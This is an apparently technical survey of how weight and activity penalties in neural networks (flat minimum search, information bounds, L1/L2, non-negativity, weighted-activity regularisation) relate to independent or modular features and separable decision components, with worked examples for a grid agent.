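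Chang and colleagues suggest a softer penalty on algorithmic mutual information for cases where strict independence is impractical. Unlike a complexity penalty, it would act on dependence directly. Suppose the training loss included the joint description length plus $\beta$ times the shared information. Design A would then have a penalty of $1{,}600 + 400\beta$ and design B, the separate design, a penalty of 2,100, so B would have the lower penalty once $\beta$ exceeded 1.25. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary summed penalty, under which A's penalty is still lower, at 2,000.

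Such a penalty would need a computable substitute for $K$. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the same is true of any practical use of independent mechanisms. A compression program can only overestimate $K$, up to the usual constant. The estimate of shared information is a difference between such overestimates, so it can be too high or too low. A compressor that failed to detect the common routine in design A would give a joint length of 2,000 bits and no shared information. Training against that compressor could then lower the penalty by disguising the routine in one of the components, leaving them as dependent as before.

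## Proofs and tests linking information in the weights to correlated features

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp penalised the precision of the weights, which is a computable substitute for description length. In the late 1990s Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber did the same in networks that learn to encode images, and the hidden units often learned to represent independent features. Later work tried to prove a general link between information in the weights and independent features. Both lines of research deal with statistical dependence between the activations of single units, so applying their results to decision components takes further steps.

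### Flat minimum search

In *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE* (short for "low-complexity coding and decoding"), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1999) trained autoencoders, networks that must reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. The hidden units' activations form a code for the input. Many researchers put the property they wanted the code to have, such as independence or sparseness, directly into the loss. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued instead for minimising the number of bits needed to describe the mappings into and out of the code, and they penalised only that number.

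Their penalty comes from a method called flat minimum search. Around the current weights, it seeks a large box, with one side for each weight, inside which the network's behaviour hardly changes. A wide box means that rough values of the weights will do. The penalty $B$ is the negative logarithm of the box's volume, which equals the number of bits needed to specify the weights, up to a constant. For a network with outputs $y_k$ and $W$ weights, it is

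$$B = \sum_{i,j}\log\sum_k\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial w_{ij}}\Big)^2 + W\log\sum_k\Bigg(\sum_{i,j}\frac{|\partial y_k/\partial w_{ij}|}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}(\partial y_l/\partial w_{ij})^2}}\Bigg)^2$$

The first half of the formula falls when the outputs become less sensitive to each weight, and it tends to prune weights and whole units. The second half compares units with one another. If the outputs are linear, it grows with the quantity

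$$\sum_{i,u}\frac{\sum_k |w_{ki}|\,|w_{ku}|}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_u\rVert}$$

where $w_{ki}$ is the weight from hidden unit $i$ to output $k$, and $w_i$ is the list of all outgoing weights of unit $i$. Each pair of units contributes an overlap between 0, if they feed entirely different outputs, and 1, if they feed the same outputs in the same proportions, whatever the signs.

Suppose two hidden units feed two outputs. In one arrangement their outgoing weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in another they are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The squared weights sum to 2 either way, so the L2 penalty is the same for both. The L1 penalty is 2 for the first arrangement and about 2.8 for the second. The overlap in flat minimum search is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Favouring wide boxes introduces a term that discourages redundant units, which L1 and L2 lack, although, as Hochreiter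 and Schmidhuber stress, nothing in their loss explicitly requires independence.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's analysis also shows that the penalty favours using few hidden units for each output, but using each hidden unit for as many outputs as possible. This does no harm in an autoencoder, where the outputs are pixels. If the outputs were the scores of four moves, the penalty would favour features common to several moves. The decision components might then share most of their features, even if the features were separate from one another. This is an inference from the formula, since Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained no agents.

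### The bars test

The main experiment used images of five by five pixels. Each of five horizontal and five vertical bars appeared independently with probability 1/5, so images contained two bars on average. In the noisy version, the intensity of each bar varied and every pixel received random noise. The network had 25 hidden units but needed only ten. Flat minimum search pruned the other 15, and each remaining unit represented one bar. Because the bars appeared independently, the activations of the units representing them were also independent.

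An autoencoder with the same 25 hidden units and no penalty, trained on the noise-free version, pruned nothing and ended with unstructured weights, so the penalty probably caused the separation. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not try L1 or L2 on the bars, so it is unclear from this test whether a cruder penalty would have done the same.

In *Source Separation as a By-Product of Regularization*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compare their codes with those from two standard methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a linear transformation that makes its outputs as independent as possible. The paper reports how many bits per pixel each code takes when every unit's activation is rounded to one of 100 levels and coded separately. The table gives this figure, followed by the image reconstruction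 error, for codes with equal numbers of units.

| Images | Units | Flat minimum search | ICA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy bars | 10 | 1.37; 1.05 | 1.68; 1.02 | 1.66; 1.03 |
| Village from the air | 10 | 0.69; 8.29 | 0.80; 7.90 | 0.80; 9.21 |
| Wood cells | 11 | 0.96; 0.84 | 0.98; 0.87 | 0.96; 0.72 |
| Striped wood | 4 | 0.39; 0.83 | 0.40; 0.86 | 0.40; 0.83 |

On the bars, the code from flat minimum search takes about 34 bits per image and the ICA code about 42, with nearly the same reconstruction error. Part of this gap may reflect dependence, because coding each unit separately wastes bits when the units are correlated. But a unit that records unneeded detail also takes extra bits, and the measure cannot distinguish these two causes. The advantage is mostly smaller on the photographs. On the wood cells, PCA was very slightly more efficient at all four levels of rounding and had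 a lower reconstruction error, although the paper describes its method as always coding more efficiently than ICA and PCA.

ICA was also at a disadvantage on the bars. It assumes that sources add up, but a pixel where two bars cross is not twice as bright. Flat minimum search had sigmoid outputs, which can represent this, and it did not need the number of sources to be specified in advance. Its better result than linear ICA here is therefore weak evidence that penalising complexity produces independence more effectively than optimising for it directly.

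LOCOCODE's success on the bars seems reliable. Lücke and Sahani later collected results on how often different methods represented all ten bars in the noise-free test. LOCOCODE did so in 96% of runs, and ordinary backpropagation in 10%. Their own methods, which assume that the strongest source determines each pixel, ranged from 81% to more than 99%.

### When the cheapest code is a dependent one

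In smaller tests, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the autoencoder eight input patterns, each with one high value among eight inputs. When the values were 0.2 and 0.8 and the network had five hidden units, seven runs out of ten ended with three statistically independent binary units, which is the most compact code for eight equally likely patterns. When they changed the values to 0 and 1 and allowed eight hidden units, almost every pattern switched on a single unit of its own.

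Units of this second kind are strongly dependent, because one unit being on means that the others are off. Total correlation puts a number on the difference. For units $z_1, \dots, z_n$ it is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$TC(z) = \sum_i H(z_i) - H(z)$$

The three-unit code has a total correlation of zero. Most runs of the second test kept seven units, and an ideal code of that kind, with all units off for the eighth pattern, has a total correlation of about 0.8 bits. The same penalty produced independent features in one set-up and dependent ones in the other. This happens because a weight attached to an input of zero can take almost any value and so needs little precision. A few extra units that each detect something like "input 5 is not zero" therefore add little to the penalty. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber describe the typical result as "low but not minimal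 redundancy", since removing the last of the redundancy can require a more complex mapping.

They also name cases where the method should work less well. When microphones record several speakers, every speaker affects every input, and no simple function of a few inputs picks out one speaker. The overlap formula helps explain this. Two parallel bars share no pixels and two crossing bars share one pixel in five, so units that draw single bars have overlaps of 0 and 0.2. The speakers lack this separation because they all affect the same inputs. In the grid agent, the horizontal and vertical components are more like the bars, because they read different coordinates and control different moves, but the identity of the target key is more like the speakers, because both components need it.

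*lococode-ica*, a modern reimplementation, supports sparse activity as a way to separate sources but does not test the original claim about weights. Its autoencoder recovers eight independent sources from mixtures much better than PCA, with an average error of 0.117 against 0.423, although a standard ICA algorithm reaches 0.021. But it replaces flat minimum search with an L1 penalty on the activations and a very small L2 penalty on the weights. The inputs are rescaled so that every rotation of the code reconstructs them equally well, and every rotation also has the same sum of squared weights, so only the penalty on activations could have picked out the sources.

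### A bound on information plus total correlation

The bars show that cheap weights can give independent features, and the eight patterns show that they need not. Achille and Soatto (2018), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, looked for a general relationship. Their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = H_{p,q}(\mathcal{D}\mid w) + \beta\, I(w;\mathcal{D})$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the network predicts the training labels. The second is the information that the weights $w$ contain about the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it is penalised. In practice, a divergence from a fixed prior replaces the information, as in the variational description length of Hinton and van Camp.

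For this information to be finite, the weights need noise. Achille and Soatto multiply each learned weight $\hat{w}$ by a random factor $\varepsilon$ that averages 1 and whose logarithm has variance $\alpha$:

$$w = \varepsilon\,\hat{w}, \qquad \log\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(-\alpha/2,\ \alpha)$$

Their prior treats all scales of weight alike, so the information in one weight is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\alpha$ plus a constant. A tenfold increase in $\alpha$ reduces this by about 1.15 nats per weight (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a given $\alpha$, the size of the weight has no effect, so halving every weight would cut an L2 penalty to a quarter but leave this penalty unchanged.

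The main result covers one linear layer, $z = Wx$, in which all weights have the same $\alpha$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and not too heavy-tailed, then

$$g(\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{I(x;z) + TC(z)}{\dim(z)} \;\le\; g(\alpha) + c, \qquad g(\alpha) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 - e^{-\alpha}\big)$$

where $\dim(z)$ is the number of units in the layer and $c$ shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The quantity in the middle combines what the whole layer reveals about its input, $I(x;z)$, with the dependence among its units.

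A short calculation shows where $g$ comes from. Once the input is fixed, only weight noise makes the units vary, and each unit has its own noise. It follows that

$$I(x;z) + TC(z) = \sum_i I(x;z_i)$$

so the bounded quantity is simply the information each unit has about the input, added up unit by unit. Now scale a unit so that the part of its activation that depends on the input has variance 1. For uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, the noise has variance $e^\alpha - 1$. If both are roughly Gaussian, as they should be when a unit adds up many inputs, the unit's information is

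$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}-1}\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1-e^{-\alpha}\big)$$

which is $g(\alpha)$. The function falls as $\alpha$ rises, so noisier weights, which hold less information, lower the total.

| $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of the noise, relative to the weight | $g(\alpha)$, nats per unit | Correlation between two units with the same learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
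| 0.1 | 32% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 131% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 437% | 0.03 | 0.05 |

### A hundred units with the same job

According to the abstract of the 2018 paper, information in the weights bounds invariance and independence above and below, so training implicitly optimises both. The theorem supports this for their total, but not for independence alone. For a layer of 100 units with $\alpha = 1$ and many uncorrelated inputs, the theorem puts the total at about 22.9 nats. It gives this total whether the units' learned weights are at right angles to one another, so that every unit responds to something different, or identical, so that the units differ only in their noise.

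| | Information about the input | Total correlation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights | 22.9 nats | 0 | 22.9 nats |
| Identical weights | 2.0 nats | 20.9 nats | 22.9 nats |

The information in the weights is the same in both versions because it depends only on $\alpha$. The bound caps total correlation at about 23 nats, but the actual value could be anywhere from zero to nearly that cap. The ceiling on shared description length had the same limitation. A large enough increase in $\alpha$ does force total correlation down. At $\alpha = 3$, the whole layer has a total of only 2.6 nats. But the layer can then carry very little information about its input, and an agent has to choose its actions using that information.

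The assumption of uncorrelated inputs is also a strong one for an agent. If both keys on the grid tend to lie up and to the right, the horizontal and vertical offsets are already correlated as inputs to the first layer. Two units that each take one of these offsets as input will then be correlated too, unless the noise in their weights is large enough to hide the signal. Achille and Soatto have a more general formula that allows for correlated inputs, but it depends on the learned weights and the covariance of the data, and it gives no uniform bound. In deeper layers, the inputs are the previous layer's activations, so assuming that they are uncorrelated comes close to assuming the result.

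An ordinary trained network has fixed weights, which correspond to $\alpha = 0$. At that value $g$ is infinite, so the bound sets no limit. Achille and Soatto argue that the randomness in common training methods has a similar effect to their penalty. But the theorem assumes a particular form of noise in the weights while the network runs, and weight decay does not add that noise.

For networks with several layers, their result covers only information about the input. The final layer cannot contain more information about the input than the most restrictive earlier layer passes on, because later processing cannot restore lost information. Total correlation is not limited in this way, because a later layer can copy one unit's activation into two units. This adds no information about the input but creates two fully dependent features.

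To connect any of this with decision components, one would sort the units into groups. If group $A$ chooses horizontal moves and group $B$ vertical ones, total correlation splits exactly:

$$TC(z) = I(z_A; z_B) + TC(z_A) + TC(z_B)$$

A low total correlation across all units would therefore guarantee little statistical dependence between the two components' activations. But reducing total correlation might not reduce that dependence, because the reduction could come entirely from units within one component becoming less dependent on one another.

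*A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) had already taken the idea towards control. It proposes that an agent store a summary of its past measurements containing only what the task requires. A driver, for instance, can decide to steer right without modelling how every surface reflects light. The paper presents "maximally independent components" as a product of the same process, and then extends the approach to systems that change over time. These components are units in the agent's summary. Even if they were independent, the parts of the agent that turn the summary into actions (left, right, up and down) could all depend on the same units.

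### What the experiments measured

The experiments in the 2018 paper test other predictions of the theory. One used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the correct labels replaced by random ones. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. Guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats per image. Memorising a label removes 2.30 nats from the first term of the loss and adds at least $2.30\,\beta$ to the second, so it should lower the total loss only when $\beta$ is below 1. Achille and Soatto found that networks switched sharply from memorising to not memorising near $\beta = 1$. Networks that did memorise held about 3 nats per random label in their weights, not far above the theoretical minimum.

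This is a good quantitative prediction, and it supports treating the penalised quantity as a measure of the information stored in the weights. It does not show how the network arranges that information among its units.

Another experiment concerned invariance, meaning that a network's activations do not reveal irrelevant features of the input. The data were handwritten digits surrounded by clutter. Suppose a representation $z$ keeps everything that the image $x$ reveals about the digit $y$. Then its information about any nuisance $n$, such as the clutter, satisfies

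$$I(z;n) \;\le\; I(z;x) - I(x;y)$$

The information the representation contains about the clutter cannot exceed the information it contains beyond the digit. Achille and Soatto estimated $I(z;n)$ and found that it fell as they raised $\beta$, as the theory predicts.

Neither experiment measured total correlation, and success at invariance does not imply independence. In the layer of 100 units, the version with identical weights carries only 2.0 nats of information about its input, against 22.9 for the version with different weights. It can therefore hold much less irrelevant information, but it is also the version whose units are dependent. When the sum of this information and total correlation is fixed, lowering the information about the input raises total correlation by the same amount.

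### Independence that disappears with the noise

A large study of a related penalty did measure total correlation. It examined variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a probability distribution, draw a random sample from it and reconstruct the input from the sample. The β-VAE, a common variant, penalises the divergence between that distribution and a fixed prior in which all units are independent. According to the lecture slides for *CS 103* (2019), this penalty equals $\beta\{I(z;x) + TC(z)\}$, with the same sum inside the braces as in Achille and Soatto's bound. The equality is exact when each unit's overall distribution matches the prior. The noise here is in the activations instead of the weights.

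In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models, covering six variants of this method and seven image datasets. They estimated total correlation both from the random samples and from the mean of each distribution, which researchers normally use as the representation after training. As the penalty grew stronger, total correlation fell between the sampled activations but generally rose between the mean activations. One exception was a variant that directly penalises the covariance of the means.

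The units with identical learned weights show how this can happen. At $\alpha = 3$ their noisy activations have a correlation of only 0.05, even though their mean activations have a correlation of exactly 1 at every level of noise. An engineer who trained an agent with noisy weights and measured low total correlation could switch the noise off for deployment and find that the features were duplicates. Low total correlation in a noisy network is therefore weak evidence that the features are independent unless total correlation is also measured on the means.

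Locatello and colleagues also prove that independence does not identify the right features. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets are just as independent, fit the data equally well and mix all the original factors. For example, if a grid agent's horizontal and vertical offsets from the key are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their sum and difference are independent too. An agent could carry the sum in one unit and the difference in another, with a total correlation of zero, yet ablating either unit would disrupt movement along both axes. In the bound, $g(\alpha)$ is the same for this agent as for one with a unit for each axis. Flat minimum search would favour the agent with a unit for each axis, because the sum and difference units must both feed the scores for both axes and so overlap completely.

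## Small networks that can be analysed exactly

Rotating the grid agent's two offsets by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, up to a change of scale. A weight penalty can therefore steer training towards one unit per axis only if rotating the units changes the penalty. In small networks, whether it does can be calculated exactly.

### Rotating two units

One example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, in which every unit adds up its weighted inputs. The network must pass the horizontal offset to the first output and the vertical offset to the second. If the hidden units' incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each hidden unit carries one offset. Rotating both weight vectors by the same angle mixes the offsets in the hidden units, but the outputs stay the same if the output weights reverse the rotation.

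For a rotation by any angle $\theta$, the penalties on the incoming weights are

$$L_2 = 2(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 2 \qquad\qquad L_1 = 2(|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|)$$

The L1 penalty rises from 2 with no rotation to 2.32 at 10 degrees and peaks at 2.83 at 45 degrees, which is the arrangement from the flat minimum search example. The L2 penalty stays at 2 at every angle because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squares, however many units there are. L2 therefore cannot favour separate units over mixed ones in a linear network.

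L1 favours separate units here only because the inputs are already separate. If the agent's sensors report the rotated offsets instead, the network can undo the rotation in its first layer, which gives one unit per axis, or in its second, which leaves the hidden units mixed. The L1 total over both layers is 4.83 either way, so L1 favours neither solution.

### What L2 fixes in a linear autoencoder

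A linear autoencoder has an encoder $W_1$, which compresses the data $X$ into a few hidden units, and a decoder $W_2$, which reconstructs the data from them. With an L2 penalty and $n$ data points, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert X - W_2W_1X\rVert^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2\big)$$

Without the penalty, one can transform the hidden units by any invertible matrix and let the decoder undo it, so the units have no preferred form. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved what the penalty changes. It rules out stretching. In the two-unit network, doubling one unit's incoming weights and halving the other's, with the reverse change in the output weights, raises the total of squared weights from 4 to 8.5. But rotations remain free. The best encoders are

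$$W_1 = O\,(I - \lambda S^{-2})^{1/2}\,U^\top$$

and the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. Here $U$ holds the data's principal directions, $S^2$ holds the variances along them, and $O$ is any rotation or reflection. The penalty shrinks weak directions more than strong ones and removes any direction whose variance is below $\lambda$.

The free rotation affects how statistically dependent the hidden units are. Suppose the data have variances of 10 and 2 along two principal directions, and $\lambda = 1$. If each hidden unit encodes one direction, the units have variances of 9 and 1 and are uncorrelated. After a 45-degree rotation, both have a variance of 5 and their correlation is 0.8. Both networks have squared weights totalling 2.8 and produce the same reconstructions.

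A singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, can recover the principal directions after training by finding the missing rotation. Kunin and colleagues did this on images of handwritten digits. It reveals the separation, as in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues, but the units themselves stay mixed. Kunin and colleagues also analysed a penalty on the combined map $W_2W_1$ instead of on the individual weights. This penalty limits what the network computes, but leaves the hidden units as arbitrary as they would be with no penalty.

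### Unequal L2 penalties

Giving each hidden unit its own penalty strength removes the free rotation. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, proved that every minimum then has one principal direction per unit, in order of variance, with only the signs undetermined. The result requires that the variances all differ and that the largest penalty strength is below the smallest variance the network must capture.

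This is because a strong direction takes larger weights, which add less to the loss in a lightly penalised unit. With the weights from the example above and strengths of 0.9 and 1.1, the total penalty is 2.72 when the stronger direction goes to the lightly penalised unit, 2.80 after a 45-degree rotation, and 2.88 when the stronger direction goes to the heavily penalised unit. The penalty for the best arrangement is thus only 3% lower than for the rotated one.

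This weak pressure makes training slow. The autoencoder quickly learns to reconstruct the data, then drifts along a narrow, almost flat valley towards the right rotation. Bao and colleagues measured the problem by the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the minimum, which limits the speed of gradient descent. For $k$ hidden units it is at least

$$2(k-1)\Big(\frac{1}{v_k}-\frac{1}{v_1}\Big)\big(v_2+\dots+v_{k-1}-(k-2)\,v_k\big)$$

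where $v_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, from the largest, $v_1$, to the smallest, $v_k$. If the variances are the whole numbers from 1 to $k$, the bound is about 38 for five units, 583 for ten and 6,173 for twenty, even with the best possible choice of penalty strengths. In tests on data with 1,000 dimensions, networks with many hidden units failed to come reasonably close to alignment within 50,000 passes through the data. The training loss gives almost no sign of this failure. Bao and colleagues got much faster alignment by adding a small rotation to each update, but that rule is not the gradient of any loss, so no penalty could reproduce it.

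Principal directions may also be the wrong components for an agent. If the horizontal and vertical offsets have equal variance and no correlation, any pair of perpendicular directions is principal, and unequal penalties would not favour one pair over another. If the keys tend to lie along a diagonal, the principal directions are the sum and difference of the offsets, so the penalty would favour units that mix the two.

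### Units that cannot be negative

The activity of many artificial units, like the firing rate of a neuron, cannot be negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) showed in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that this limit makes rotations that would otherwise have equal loss differ in loss, if the loss also includes the units' squared activity, which they call energy.

Suppose two independent factors each range from −1 to 1. A unit that computes 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second can reach −1.4, so it needs a constant bias of 1.4 to stay non-negative. A unit with a weight of 1 on a single factor needs a bias of only 1. In general, for factors with variance $\sigma^2$ that range from $-a$ to $a$, and with $M_{jk}$ as the weight from factor $k$ to unit $j$, the lowest average energy is

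$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = (\sigma^2+a^2)\sum_{j,k}M_{jk}^2 + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

The first term is an ordinary L2 penalty on the incoming weights, and rotation leaves it unchanged. The second term is zero only if each unit responds to at most one factor. For two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the energy is 2.67 when each factor has its own unit and 4.67 after a 45-degree rotation.

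The weight penalty helps indirectly, by stopping the network from shrinking all its activity towards zero and compensating with very large output weights. When Whittington and colleagues trained small linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors, the units separated the factors only if the loss combined all three of non-negativity, an activity penalty and an L2 penalty on the weights. L1 penalties on the weights did not separate the factors, probably because the network received them already mixed.

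In a corrected version of their paper, Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem holds only if the hidden units are linear functions of the factors. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common kind in modern networks, outputs zero for negative inputs, so it can avoid negative activity without an added bias. In their counterexample, four such units respond to the positive and negative parts of the factors' sum and difference. Every unit mixes the two factors, yet the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with output weights of the same total size.

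Four units that each respond to the positive or negative part of a single factor also have an energy of 2/3, because rotation preserves sums of squares. In this example, then, letting the units switch off makes the energies of separate and mixed features equal again.

The case for non-linear networks therefore rests on simulations. Whittington and colleagues found that in deep ReLU networks with distorted inputs, the later layers separated the factors while the early layers stayed mixed. They also trained variational autoencoders with non-negative average activations on images of simple 3D scenes. A stronger weight penalty improved separation, though the usual loss for these models already restrains activity.

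In one of their tasks, a model on a 16-by-16 grid had to predict its location, whether an object was present, and the best move towards the nearest object. When objects changed position between worlds, one group of units represented location and another represented position relative to objects, but the two kinds of information mixed when the objects stayed in the same places. Even when the groups were separate, all four moves relied on the object-related group, so separate features again did not imply separate decision components.

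### Which combinations of values occur

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced the assumption of independence with an exact condition for linear, non-negative autoencoders that reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Let $s_j$ be the value of factor $j$, measured from its mean and with its sign chosen so that it reaches at least as far above the mean as below. The units of the best network separate if and only if every possible mixture $w$ satisfies

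$$\Big(\min_i\, w^\top s^{[i]}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq j'} w_jw_{j'}\langle s_js_{j'}\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j\min_i s_j^{[i]}\Big)^2$$

where $i$ runs over the data points and angle brackets mean an average. The first term reflects the bias that a mixed unit would need, and the right-hand side reflects the biases of separate units. (Mixtures that contain only one factor do not count.)

Suppose the horizontal and vertical offsets each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and all nine combinations are equally common. For a unit that adds the two offsets, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so mixing raises the energy. If the agent never meets the combinations (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the lowest possible sum is −1 and the average product is −2/7. The left side then falls to 0.43, and the best network has mixed units.

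The units separate even when the offsets have a correlation of 0.9, as long as all four extreme combinations of the offsets occur. Each unit then carries one offset, but the units' activities are as correlated as the offsets. A penalty can therefore separate what units respond to without lowering their total correlation, the quantity in Achille and Soatto's bound.

The strength of the weight penalty, $\lambda$, does not appear in the condition. Dorrell and colleagues show that, for a fixed size of code, the L2 penalty is lowest whenever the factors' encodings are at right angles to one another, whether or not they align with single units. The activity cost determines which of these arrangements is optimal. In this setting, strengthening weight decay would therefore not turn a mixed solution into a separate one.

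The condition was very precise in linear tests, where removing one data point turned a separate solution into a mixed one. Non-linear networks showed the same pattern more loosely. In one task, a ReLU network took as input an image with a single bright pixel and output the pixel's region and its position within that region. The hidden layer separated the two outputs under penalties on weights and activity. Removing extreme combinations from the data caused much more mixing than adding correlations that kept all the extremes, even when both changes made the outputs equally dependent.

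Dorrell and colleagues also trained linear recurrent networks to track their own position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was in a random place, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. Position and reward stayed in separate units even when only a small share of rooms had randomly placed rewards, but not when every room had fixed rewards.

This suggests that an engineer could check whether the training situations cover the extremes of each component's inputs in combination. Very rare combinations may not help, because Dorrell and colleagues found that networks allowed to make some errors ignore points with very low probability. The exact condition counts those points fully because it assumes perfect reconstruction.

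### A penalty on weights multiplied by activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, derived a penalty that combines weights and activity, starting from noise that depends on how active a unit is. A unit $j$ with activity $h_j$ has noise $\eta_j$ with variance $\sigma_n^2|h_j|^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the variance is the same for every unit. With $\alpha = 1$, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process, which roughly describes some real neurons. With $\alpha = 2$, the standard deviation grows in proportion to activity.

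In a network with one hidden layer, the noise changes the output by $W_2\eta$. Each unit's noise is independent, so the average increase in squared error is

$$\Delta L = \sigma_n^2\sum_{k,j}[W_2]_{kj}^2\,|h_j|^\alpha$$

For $\alpha = 0$, the expression does not depend on activity and is an L2 penalty on the output weights. Adding constant noise to hidden units is therefore equivalent to L2 here, and cannot favour separation for the same reason that L2 cannot. For higher $\alpha$, a strong output weight adds more to the loss when it belongs to an active unit.

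The formula simplifies in two linear cases. With $\alpha = 2$ and independent inputs of equal variance, it becomes each unit's squared incoming weights multiplied by its squared outgoing weights. With $\alpha = 1$ and only one input active at a time, it becomes the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights multiplied by its squared outgoing weights, a product that Qian and colleagues call $L_{12}$.

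In deeper networks, noise from one layer passes through all the later ones, which makes an exact formula intractable. Qian and colleagues instead add up the error that each layer's noise causes in the inputs to the next layer. This gives the weighted-activity penalty:

$$L_{WA} = \sum_\ell\sum_{k,j}[W_\ell]_{kj}^2\,|h_{\ell,j}|^\alpha$$

The table compares the penalties on the two-unit network. The factors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and L1 and L2 apply only to the incoming weights. For the two penalties that involve activity, the units are linear and have just enough bias to stay non-negative.

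| Penalty | What it acts on | Separate units | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Weights | 2 | 2 |
| L2 with strengths 0.9 and 1.1 | Weights | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | Weights | 2 | 2.83 |
| Squared incoming × squared outgoing weights | Weights | 2 | 2 |
| $L_{12}$ | Weights | 2 | 2.83 |
| Squared activity | Activity | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Weighted activity, $\alpha = 2$ | Weights and activity | 2.67 | 4.67 |

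The differences in the last two rows disappear for the four ReLU units in Whittington and colleagues' counterexample, so the arithmetic is not enough to determine what happens in non-linear networks.

Qian and colleagues tested small networks on a task that splits perfectly into four parts, with each of four outputs a random non-linear function of its own input. The networks were fully connected at the start and had three hidden layers of 32 leaky ReLU units, which pass on a tenth of any negative input. After training, the researchers grouped units with similar incoming weights and looked for four clear groups in each layer.

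Networks formed the four groups when trained with noise at $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 2$, but not at $\alpha = 0$ or without noise. The weighted-activity penalty produced the groups without noise. L2 weight decay did not, even though the task required no interaction between the four parts. This is direct evidence that ordinary weight decay does not always separate components when the task allows it.

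A penalty on squared activity alone also produced groups but left many units permanently inactive. When activity is weighted, a unit with small outgoing weights is barely penalised for its activity, so it can become useful again later. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, produced groups too, because the noise it adds grows with activity in the same way as for $\alpha = 2$.

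The evidence against L1 is weaker than the evidence against L2 because the L1 results are harder to interpret. In a small linear network that copied four inputs, L1 gave sparse connections that Qian and colleagues classify as non-modular, while $L_{12}$ gave clear groups. In the deep networks, L1 removed so many connections that the measure of grouping became unstable. The $L_{12}$ results show that a penalty on weights alone can produce groups, at least when the inputs are already separate, though $L_{12}$ left some units inactive in the deep networks.

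The weighted-activity penalty gave less modular connections with sigmoid or tanh units than with leaky ReLUs. Qian and colleagues had predicted this from their formula, in which the slope of a unit's response scales the pressure on its weights. Sigmoid and tanh units saturate, meaning that their output levels off for large inputs, so their slope there is almost zero. For small inputs, tanh is nearly linear, and linear networks trained with $\alpha = 2$ noise did not form groups at all.

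Some tasks require components to interact, as when both parts of the grid agent need the identity of the target key. Qian and colleagues tested such a case by rotating two of the four inputs together by 45 degrees, either before or after the non-linear functions. When the rotation came before the functions, the network mixed the two channels in its first layer and kept all four separate afterwards. When the rotation came after them, the network kept the channels separate until the last layer. The penalty confined the interaction to a single layer, which would make it easier for an engineer to find.

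The main practical obstacle is the amount of data. To discover that an output ignores an input, training needs enough nearby examples to show that changing the input has no effect. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples grows as

$$N^* \sim \beta D\left(\frac{L}{\Delta x}\right)^{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of separate inputs, $L$ is the range of each, $\Delta x$ is the distance over which the functions are nearly straight, and $\beta$ allows for error. If $L/\Delta x$ is 10, two inputs need about $200\beta$ examples and four need about $40{,}000\beta$. Their simulations also showed exponential growth. With enough data, networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty tolerated noise better than those trained with L2, and this advantage appeared as the groups formed.

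Building the separation into the network's architecture avoids much of this difficulty. In another experiment, Qian and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only examples in which both inputs had the same sign. All the networks had weight decay. Those with a separate channel for each input usually predicted the function correctly when the signs differed, while fully connected networks of the same size did not. But about two or three of every 20 networks with separate channels learned a different function that fitted the training examples equally well.

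## Experiments with networks trained on several tasks

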